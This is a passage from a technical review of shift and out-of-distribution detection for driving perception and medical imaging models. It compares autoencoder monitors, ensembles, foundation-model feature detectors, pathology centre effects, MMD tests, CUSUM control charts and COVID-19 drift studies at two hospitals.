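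Training on simulated fog alone did not help in real fog. On ACDC's foggy scenes, a model trained on Cityscapes images with artificial fog scored 45.6%, while one trained on the original clear images scored 46.4%. Another model, trained on both artificial and real fog, scored 51.2%.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) warns against relying on clear-weather tests. The more the weather or location differed from that in Cityscapes, the less well a model's accuracy on Cityscapes predicted its accuracy under the new conditions.

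### Monitors that score the whole picture

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, compared a shift detector with the actual loss of segmentation accuracy on real recordings. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on the same images as the segmentation network. They measured the quality of each reconstruction in decibels:

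PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

A low value suggests an unfamiliar image. The researchers compared the distribution of these values in new images with their distribution in the training images, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other. They proposed raising an alarm when this distance exceeds twice the distance for held-out images from the original collection.

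| Trained on | Tested on | Distance | Alarm | Segmentation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, held out | 1.3 dB | No | 15 points |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K | 8.3 dB | Yes | 55 points |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.4 dB | Yes | 30 points |
| BDD100K | BDD100K, held out | 0.5 dB | No | 5 points |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes | 0.7 dB | No | 10 points |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.8 dB | Yes | 10 points |

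KITTI, which was recorded in and around one German city, has the largest distance from the training data under both autoencoders, but it never causes the largest loss of accuracy. Models trained on BDD100K lose about the same amount of accuracy on Cityscapes and KITTI, yet only KITTI is flagged. The distance is useful for detecting a change of camera or scenery, but it is a poor measure of lost accuracy. It is also computed over a set of images, at least 200 in this test, so the experiment does not measure warning time or the false alarm rate for a moving car.

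Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, tested a similar monitor on shorter sequences from Synthia, a simulated dataset. They trained it on scenes at dawn and tested it on other routes at dawn, at night, in fog, in rain and in different seasons. Scores for single frames overlapped across conditions, but averaging over 50 frames, or ten seconds of driving, separated dawn from every other condition perfectly. A car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. That delay is acceptable for detecting nightfall but too long for a sudden fog bank.

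That perfect result comes from only 1,775 familiar images, enough for 35 ten-second sequences. Even with no false alarms in 35 independent sequences, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The score also did not indicate how well the segmentation network was working. Among the unfamiliar images, accuracy tended to be higher when the reconstruction was worse.

Mild changes are harder to detect. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports frame-level detection of fog at three densities, which by the usual formula correspond to visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The detector's AUROC was 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88 respectively. Missing the lightest fog may not matter much, but a driver would want to know about the densest, and detection was far from perfect even there.

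*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes monitoring inputs with features from foundation models, which would avoid training a new autoencoder for each car.

### Predicting that the car will leave the road

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) built SelfOracle, a monitor designed to warn before a car crashes or leaves the road. They tested it only in a simulator, with three networks that steer a car at up to 30 mph. In 72 simulations on three tracks, they added rain, snow, fog and darkness to the sunny conditions the networks were trained in.

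SelfOracle averages an autoencoder's reconstruction error over several frames. To set the alarm threshold θ, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from sunny driving. If F(x) is the share of that distribution below x, and ε is the false alarm rate they were willing to accept, then:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

The study divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and counted a failure as predicted if the alarm came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the looser setting.

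| Accepted rate ε | Failures predicted | False alarms, sunny | False alarms, changed conditions | Share of alarms correct, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results table gives 4.6%. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a rate of 4.6% would mean about 55 false alarms an hour in sunny weather. The stricter setting would reduce this to two or three but miss almost half of the failures.

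Stocco and colleagues also report that SelfOracle could warn of a crash up to six seconds ahead with little loss of performance. They caution that this may result from their design, in which rain or darkness built up gradually over the track. The monitor may have recognised only the bad weather that lasted until the crash, not anything about the crash itself.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with later methods on 265 failures in the same simulator. Their main alternative was an ensemble of steering networks, which raises an alarm when the networks' steering angles differ too much. Another of the methods, ThirdEye, uses maps of the image areas that most influence a network's output. The table's last column covers failures that the researchers caused in sunny weather by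 using badly trained steering networks.

| Monitor | Found 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Share of alarms correct | Found in sunny weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 93% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% | 95% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | 95% |

A car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds. The larger ensemble took 18 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor, so computing time is not an obvious obstacle for steering networks this small.

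### The problem of harmless novelty

The main objection to these monitors is that they may raise an alarm in a new town on a bright day, when the car can drive well. SelfOracle's results support this objection. At the looser setting, it raised 405 correct alarms in changed conditions and 1,027 false ones. Most of the false alarms presumably occurred because the scene looked different, although the car could still handle it. Similarly, the segmentation network trained on BDD100K scored only five points lower on KITTI than on new BDD100K images, but the autoencoder flagged KITTI as a serious shift.

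But a driving system sometimes does worse in a new town. SparseDrive's path error roughly doubled in Singapore, and a driver would probably want a warning of that. The appearance of a place is not enough to predict whether this will happen, much as a change of scanner was not enough for Guan and Zhou to predict whether their tumour classifier would fail.

One approach is to raise an alarm when the system is likely to make an error. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trained a second model to predict when a driving model would fail. The paper found that predicting a failure was easier than predicting the right driving decision. However, such a predictor learns from past failures, so it may not recognise a new kind.

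An ensemble needs no examples of failure, and Grewal and colleagues provide the best evidence for using one. In sunny weather, where the scenery was familiar and the steering was at fault, SelfOracle found only 57% of the failures, while the ensembles found more than 90%. However, the ensembles scored images from earlier simulations and did not include the faulty networks that were driving. They may have detected that the car was already drifting out of its lane, which is useful, rather than predicted that a network was about to make a mistake.

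Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only in sunny weather on familiar tracks. An ensemble's networks could also disagree in unfamiliar weather that the car handles safely, and this experiment would not show it. The 96% precision is therefore not evidence that ensembles avoid false alarms in unfamiliar but safe conditions. A better test would include many failure-free drives in new towns and mild weather.

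Confidence scores from perception networks are an easier way to estimate error, but they miss many mistakes. For the winner of the BRAVO challenge, a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly labelled pixels also accepted 39% of the wrong ones, averaged over real and simulated conditions. Object detectors also give no score to objects they fail to detect. YOLO11m's confidence matched its accuracy as well at night as by day, but the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55% by day to 36% at night.

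### What the car does after the alarm

Recorded drives can show whether an alarm came before a mistake, but not whether it would have prevented an accident. Braking would have changed every later frame and the behaviour of the driver behind, and a driver asked to take over might have needed two seconds or ten. The evaluation of SelfOracle has the same limit, because Stocco and colleagues scored saved simulator images and never let an alarm change the car's course. Some production cars, including Teslas, already warn of poor visibility, but those warnings don't show how a research monitor's alarms would affect a drive.

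In a simulator, researchers can connect the monitor to the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an experimental emergency braking system designed to keep a simulated Audi A4 from hitting pedestrians. The system's radar calculates the time to a collision, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and an autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data.

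SMIRK uses an autoencoder to prevent unnecessary braking. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) explains that a human driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but that unnecessary braking could cause a rear-end collision. The system therefore rejects detections in unfamiliar input. This is reasonable for its first version, which had to handle only one pedestrian on a straight road in perfect conditions. In fog, the same rule could reject a correct detection, and the car would then not brake for a pedestrian whom the driver may not see either.

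## Detectors built on foundation-model features

Most of the driving monitors above learn what is normal from one collection of images. A foundation model is a large network trained on much broader data, and developers reuse its features for other tasks. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. Some detectors in earlier sections use foundation-model features, including PixOOD for road obstacles and Kahya and colleagues' detector for tissue slides.

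### Distance from reference images, or from words

Developers pass a set of reference images through the foundation model and keep the feature vector of each. The reference images are usually those that trained the car's or hospital's own model. A new image goes through the same network, and the detector measures how far its vector f lies from the reference vectors. The simplest version averages the reference vectors into one vector, m, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

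similarity(x) = (f · m) / (|f| |m|)

A low value marks the image as unfamiliar. Other versions estimate how common such a vector is among the reference images, for example with a normalising flow or a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell-shaped distributions).

CLIP and similar vision-language models also turn text into vectors, and their training places an image close to its caption. A detector can therefore compare an image with the written names of the known classes and needs no reference images. If sₖ is the image's similarity to the name of class k, a common score is:

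confidence(x) = maxₖ [ exp(sₖ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ]

The constant τ controls how much small differences between matches affect the score. The score is again a softmax confidence, so an image that matches every name poorly can still score high if it matches one a little better than the rest.

Broad training might help with unknowns like the dogs that Li and colleagues' network could not separate from cats, because a model trained on millions of varied pictures has probably learned to tell the two apart.

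When a detector uses a foundation model's features, it is unclear what "outside the training data" means. DINOv2 was almost certainly trained on images of moose, even if the car's object detector was not. In practice these detectors measure distance from the reference images, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect the car's own model from unfamiliar inputs. They are harder to test, because the test images may not be new to the foundation model. DINOv2's training data include Cityscapes and ACDC, with ACDC's foggy streets, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what CLIP was trained on. A good result on boxes and tyres may be weak evidence of how well a detector handles an object that is also new to the foundation model.

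### DINOv2 and road obstacles

Shoeb and colleagues trained a segmentation network with a DINOv2 feature extractor on Cityscapes and scored each pixel by its largest logit. They then trained a second version on images with unknown objects pasted in, using the maximized-entropy method. FPR95 is a false alarm rate here.

| Training | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
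|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known categories only | 0.43 | 4.3% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 12.9% | 0.41 |
| With pasted objects | 0.82 | 1.0% | 0.39 | 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.59 |

The pasted objects made a large difference, at a cost of about 2 percentage points in the overlap between predicted and correct known categories. The contribution of DINOv2 is less clear. Compared with maximized entropy on an older network, its AUPRC was slightly lower on the obstacle track and higher on LostAndFound-NoKnown. (The older version also had an extra step to remove false alarms.)

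PixOOD also uses DINOv2 features, and without any pasted objects it had a higher AUPRC on the obstacle track and about the same on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The scoring method evidently matters as well as the features, because PixOOD's method performed far better with these features than the largest logit did.

### Monitoring the whole camera image

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) gave each camera image a single score. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images each detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. All three detectors use a normalising flow, and the Grounding DINO detector uses only that model's image encoder.

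| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found obstacles | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Objects painted into Cityscapes | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
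| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

The results for real weather are the most convincing. The familiar images show ACDC's streets in clear weather, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a different city. Real rain remains difficult. Grounding DINO detected every image with artificial drops on the lens but missed a third of those taken in real rain.

DINOv2 did worst in every row, despite its good results on road obstacles. It is trained to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture, which helps it recognise a car in fog but may also make the fog harder to detect.

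To test whether broad training was responsible for the gains, Keser and colleagues also compared Grounding DINO with the same type of network trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet network missed 44% of the Lost and Found images and 53% of those with painted objects. The advantage of broad training was less consistent for weather. With a Gaussian mixture, a CLIP network missed 47% of the images with dense fog, while its ImageNet counterpart missed 28%. Broad training therefore seems to help more with unfamiliar objects than with weather. GradNorm, a score computed from the gradients of the car's own segmentation network, missed 6% of the images with dense fog and none of those with raindrops, but 94% of those with painted objects.

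Even in the result for objects, the detector may be responding partly to the streets. Lost and Found has different streets from Cityscapes, and the experiment had no control group of Lost and Found streets without obstacles. The same caution applies to the detector's perfect score on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle images, which also differ from Cityscapes in country, camera and road surface.

The harmless-novelty problem from the previous section remains. At the usual threshold, the Grounding DINO monitor flagged almost every image from Indian roads, so a car that stopped at each alarm could not drive there. Keser and colleagues instead ranked the Indian images by familiarity and kept only the most familiar ones. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes had an average overlap of 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The ranking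 carries some information about errors, but rejecting three-quarters of the images raised the overlap by only about six points.

A monitor may predict errors better from the driving network's output than from its internal features. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict when the average error of LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, would exceed half a metre. They measured novelty in much the same way as detectors built on foundation models, with Gaussian mixtures, but used LaneSegNet's own features. Novelty predicted the errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. A small network trained to predict errors from the features reached 0.78, and one given only the predicted lanes reached 0.83. Adding the features to the predicted lanes brought no clear improvement.

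Other researchers describe in words what a car should expect. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models as checks on whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for. The checks need no task-specific training, and developers can rewrite the conditions if the rules change. *ALOOD* (2026) uses CLIP's text vectors to detect unknown objects in lidar data. It needs only the text encoder from CLIP, and a car could store the vectors for the class names in advance because the names don't change during a drive.

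### Medical images and written diagnoses

In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested scores that use class names on three kinds of medical image. Each task had two known classes, such as normal retina and diabetic retinopathy, and most groups had about 300 images.

They then replaced the plain class names with hierarchical prompts, in which ChatGPT-4o described each class at several levels, covering the disease, the organ, the type of image and visible signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. The table gives AUROC. "Softmax" is the confidence score described above.

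| Known images | Unfamiliar images | Largest similarity | Softmax | Softmax with hierarchical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Other eye diseases | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Retina | Ultra-wide-field camera | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Retina | Everyday photographs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Chest X-ray | COVID-19 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Chest X-ray | CT | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Chest X-ray | Everyday photographs | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
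| Lung tissue | Another lung cancer | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Lung tissue | Colon tissue | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Lung tissue | Everyday photographs | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The standard scores did worse than chance on images from the new retinal camera and on colon tissue, both of which Ju and colleagues classify as covariate shifts. This weakness is predictable for scores that compare images with class names. A diabetic retina still matches the words "diabetic retinopathy" when photographed with another camera, so the score need not fall.

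Hierarchical prompts helped greatly with the retinal camera, perhaps because they also describe the type of image. They made no difference for colon tissue, and they made everyday photographs harder to distinguish from chest X-rays. With a single level of description, the AUROC for those photographs was only 0.13. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models confidently put all such photographs in one class. General-purpose CLIP separated them from medical images almost perfectly in all three tasks, although it classified retinas and X-rays poorly. A hospital could use CLIP to check images before passing them to a medical model.

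Training on 50 examples of each known class gave mixed results. With hierarchical prompts, the best method trained this way raised the AUROC for other eye diseases from 0.67 to 0.74, but lowered it for the new camera from 0.88 to 0.62. A department would need to know which shift to expect before choosing a detector.

Text works better when combined with an example image. Kahya and colleagues average the text vector for each known cancer with the vector of one example slide, giving them equal weight. On the pancreatic cancers mentioned earlier, the detector missed 46% of slides with text alone, 26% with the example slide alone and 19% with the combination. The miss rate varied with the choice of example. Over 30 random choices, its standard deviation was 23 percentage points with the example slide alone and 13 with the combination.

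### The hospital's signature in tissue features

Pathology foundation models learn from very large numbers of tissue images, mostly without labels. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training captures any difference between images, including differences in staining and scanning.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strong this signature is. They took 2,000 patches showing five cancer types from five medical centres and computed their features with ten foundation models. From the features of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Some patches may not contain enough tissue to reveal the cancer type, but a patch that reveals nothing about the cancer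 can still reveal the laboratory.

They also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculated a robustness index:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten models to score above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 predicted the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of the predicted type came from the same centre as the test patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

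Later models have the same problem to varying degrees. Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) puts their robustness scores between 0.46 and 0.88, and reports that correcting both the stain and the features did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

A distance-based detector will therefore respond strongly to a change of hospital. Suppose a new hospital moves a slide's features by 4 units and a new disease moves them by 2, in an unrelated direction. An ordinary slide from the new hospital is 4 units from the reference slides, while a rare tumour from the old hospital is 2 units away. A threshold of 3 flags every slide from the new hospital and misses the tumour. A threshold below 2 catches the tumour but still flags the ordinary slides from the new hospital. Guan and Zhou saw this kind of strong response to a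 change of hospital at both of their new hospitals, including the one where the classifier still worked.

Kahya and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same effect. The lung cancers they treated as known came from one collection, and they tested colon cancers from that collection and two others. When the detector worked patch by patch, its AUROC was 0.81 for colon cancers from the same collection and 0.92 and 0.96 for those from the others. Breast cancers showed the same order (0.87, 0.90 and 0.96), but pancreatic cancers were easier to detect when they came from the same collection, so the source of the slides is not the only influence.

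The pattern largely disappears with features computed for the whole slide, where colon cancers scored between 0.97 and 0.99 in all three collections. Similarly, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour and found less trace of the scanner in whole-slide features than in patch features. Even so, the best models lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data greatly reduced the loss. A laboratory could likewise add its own ordinary slides to a detector's reference set, so that its stain no longer counts as new.

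Developers can also weaken the signature. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes extra training that raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 on the benchmark Kömen and colleagues introduced. This should make an unfamiliar disease easier to isolate, but it should also make the features less useful for detecting a faulty stain or a new scanner. A laboratory that wants to detect both kinds of change may need two sets of features.

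### Gains and computing costs in the two fields

In both fields, foundation-model features help most when the unfamiliar thing is a distinct kind of object or tissue, such as an obstacle on the road, an object edited into a street scene, or, in pathology, a cancer from another organ. Rare lung cancers remain harder to detect. Results for changes in appearance show no common pattern across the two fields. In driving, foundation-model monitors detect night and snow well but often miss light fog and real rain. In medicine, the result depends on which score the detector uses. Scores based on feature distance can change too much when images come from a new hospital, while scores based on similarity to class names may not change at all when images come from a new camera.

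The computation these detectors need is a bigger obstacle in a car. Keser and colleagues' best detector, which used Grounding DINO's larger image encoder, was also among the slowest, processing only 16 full-size images per second on a server graphics card. CLIP's smallest version processed 64, and the DINOv2 model in the table processed 35. Sixteen images per second may be enough for a weather monitor, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre between images, but the monitor has to share the car's much smaller computer with the networks that drive the car. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only some of the images or shrinking them first.

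A pathology laboratory has more time, and if its classifier already uses a foundation model, the detector adds very little computation. With whole-slide features, Kahya and colleagues' method needs one comparison per known class. With patch features, it needs one per patch for each class, so a slide with 3,000 patches and two known classes needs 6,000 comparisons, which is far less work than computing the features. A larger model may not help much. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology models under 11 kinds of image disturbance and found that medium-sized models were at least as robust as larger ones.

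## Statistical tests on streams of clinical images

Most of the medical detectors above score one image at a time, so they can miss a change that affects only the mix of patients. If an eye clinic that used to see people of all ages starts to see mainly people over 80, each new image still resembles some of the training images, and none is unusual enough for a detector to flag. Detecting the change requires comparing many new images with many old ones. Hospitals can do this with a two-sample test, repeated as new images arrive.

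### How a batch test works

A hospital that monitors a model in this way typically follows these steps:

1. Choose a reference window, a set of images on which it knows how well the model works.
2. Collect a current window, such as the past month's images.
3. Run every image through a network that reduces it to a compact representation, usually a few dozen or a few hundred numbers.
4. Compute a test statistic, one number for how far apart the two sets of representations are.
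5. Work out the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed.
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

A common test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the similarity of images within each window with their similarity across the two windows. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use this version, where z₁ to zₘ are the representations of the reference images and z′₁ to z′ₙ those of the current images:

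MMD² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (m² − m) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ κ(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) / (n² − n) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ κ(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) / (mn)

The kernel κ measures similarity. It is 1 for two identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ)

The constant σ is the median distance between images. In an invented example, images have an average similarity of 0.6 within each window. If the average similarity across the windows is also 0.6, MMD² is 0. If it is 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

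Whether 0.2 is a lot depends on the data, so researchers compare it with chance by shuffling. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, pool 200 reference images and 200 current ones, split the 400 at random into two new groups of 200, and compute the statistic again. They do this 999 times. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any other. With b for the number of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

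p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

Nine such splits would give a p-value of 0.01.

Black-box shift detection compares the monitored model's outputs instead of the images. In the version that Roschewitz and colleagues describe, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of predicted probabilities. Because there are multiple tests, each has to meet a stricter significance level, which for 14 classes is 0.05 / 14, or about 0.004. Neither this kind of test nor the kind that compares images needs correct diagnoses for the new images.

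At the 5% level, a test raises a false alarm in one run out of twenty when nothing has changed. A weekly test therefore averages 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05), and the chance of a year without one is about 7%. Testing more models produces more false alarms. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses 17 radiology programs that it developed itself. One weekly test for each would produce about 44 false alarms a year. A level of 0.1% would cut this to about one a year in total, but the tests would also miss more real changes.

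### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process goes wrong, and hospitals can use them to follow one number per day, such as the average OOD score of that day's images. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when the number is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations over many days. If xᵢ is the number on day i and μ₀ its usual mean, the sum for upward changes is:

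Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, and a second sum tracks downward changes in the same way. k is commonly set to half a standard deviation and h to four standard deviations.

If the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, each day adds about half a standard deviation to the sum, which crosses the limit after a little over a week. The three-sigma chart needs a day more than two standard deviations above the new mean, which occurs about once in 44 days. The CUSUM chart detects the shift sooner but gives false alarms more often. If the daily numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, it gives one about every 168 days, compared with every 370 for the three-sigma chart.

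Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration compared the two charts in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, simulating two months at a hospital that receives 100 images a day. When they raised the share of CT slices in the wrong orientation from under 1% to between 3% and 5%, the CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days later. The three-sigma chart crossed its limit on day 34, then mostly stayed just inside it. When 2% to 4% of the images in a stream of chest X-rays were not chest X-rays, the CUSUM chart detected the change on the first day.

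The CUSUM chart also detected the addition of 3% to 5% children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones within a day, but it had raised false alarms before that. Using the chart was still more practical than checking each film, because the underlying per-image detector had a specificity of 85% and would wrongly flag about 14 adults a day to find three or four children. The chart can't identify the cause of a drift, and the FDA researchers point out that the hospital or the machine, rather than the patients' age, may have triggered the alarm. The study also used simulated days. Real days vary with weekends, flu seasons and staff holidays, which would widen the control limits or add false alarms.

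### Two hospitals during the arrival of COVID-19

Researchers could study the COVID-19 pandemic as a large natural change with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken from 2016 to 2020, of 78,542 adults at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital group near Toronto. COVID-19 caused a pattern of lung changes that had been uncommon before, and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

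Kore and colleagues monitored a classifier that detects 14 findings. For each image, they combined 512 numbers from an autoencoder with the classifier's 14 outputs. Each test used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with 30 days between the periods. When a period had too few patients to provide 500 images, they extended it until it did.

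The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly constant throughout. Kore and colleagues did not correct the p-values for repeated testing, but the alarm is unlikely to be due to chance because it coincided with the pandemic.

A flat AUROC is not strong evidence that the change did no harm, because none of the 14 findings was COVID-19, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. An average can also hide changes that cancel out. When Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores of some individual findings changed more.

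In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) analysed all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from July 2019 to June 2021 at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Their monitor compares a 30-day window, moved forward one day at a time, with a reference window from October to December 2019. It combines image features, model outputs and data about the patient and scan into one distance between the two windows, and raises an alarm when that distance passes a threshold chosen in advance.

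The table gives the share of windows in which the AUROC for a finding stayed within three standard deviations of its usual value.

| Finding | No drift alarm | Drift alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Oedema | 85% | 81% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% |

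The AUROC for an enlarged heart fell sharply and stayed low, but that for lung opacity improved from May 2020. Merkow and colleagues call the alarm "sensitive but not specific" for changes in performance. But their data contain only one big event, and a language model derived the labels from reports. If the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote their reports, some of the apparent changes in performance could come from the labels.

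The published counts imply that the alarm began about 27 days after Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. Much of this delay comes from the 30-day window, which at first still held mostly older images. The monitor raised no false alarm in 234 earlier windows, but these overlap heavily and cover only about eight months, including the three-month reference period.

The Boston alarm stayed on for about 15 months because Merkow and colleagues kept comparing new images with those from 2019. Kore and colleagues moved both windows forward, so their test responded when the wave began and again when it ended. A moving reference avoids a permanent alarm but can miss a slow change, since each month may differ very little from the one two months earlier. A fixed reference catches slow changes, but after a lasting change the alarm stays on and gives no further information until someone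 measures the model's performance again and chooses a new reference.

### How many images a test needs

Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the patient mix. In their terms, a 40% increase in men means that 40% of the images in the current window come only from men, while the other 60% come from the usual mix of patients. If men normally made up half of the patients, their share would rise to 70%. With 500 images in each window, the test detected no increase up to 50%, and the p-value never fell below 0.1. The test did detect a 40% increase when each window had 4,000 images.

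The time needed to collect 4,000 images depends on the hospital. The table converts the image counts from the two COVID-19 studies into days and adds a hypothetical small hospital.

| Hospital | Chest X-rays a day | Days for 500 | Days for 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium Health Partners | 131 | 4 | 31 |
| Massachusetts General | 124 | 4 | 32 |
| Small hospital (assumed) | 20 | 25 | 200 |

A test that needs 4,000 scans is impractical for less common types of scan. One of the Mayo Clinic's programs, which processes images of the neck arteries, runs about four times a week, so it would take 19 years to reach that number.

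With 4,000 images, the tests detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before they detected it. Young adults are rare at Trillium, so a 5% increase nearly doubles their share, from 6% to about 11%. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences in detection, though, because the tests detected an increase in inpatients, the largest group, more easily than one in outpatients. Kore and colleagues warn that a monitor may therefore protect some groups of patients better than others.

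The figure of 4,000 also depends on the representation. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes in the sex ratio of chest X-ray patients in 85% of trials with 250 images, and in all trials with 1,000, using features from self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels. Tests using features from networks trained with labels missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even in large samples. Trillium would take about eight days to collect 1,000 images. A hospital with too few images might gain more from a better representation than from waiting to collect more.

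With very large samples of images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and the p-value stays near zero whether the change is small or large. Merkow and colleagues switched from significance tests to distances partly for this reason. If two hospitals had the same shift and used the same 5% significance level, the larger one could get an alarm every week and the smaller one none, although their patients were at equal risk.

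### A change in who the patients are

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs from California to study changes in the patient mix. They trained a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist. Its sensitivity was 66% overall but ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. If a clinic mainly served a group for which sensitivity was low, the classifier would miss more disease than its published average suggested, even if none of the images were unusual.

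The 50% sensitivity is for Native American patients, who had only 261 test images. The published figures imply that about 45 of those images showed referable disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The 54% for white patients is more reliable because it is based on 2,977 images. Specificity for white patients was 99%, so a lower decision threshold might catch some of the missed cases. Koch and colleagues say their classifier would need such an adjustment before anyone used it.

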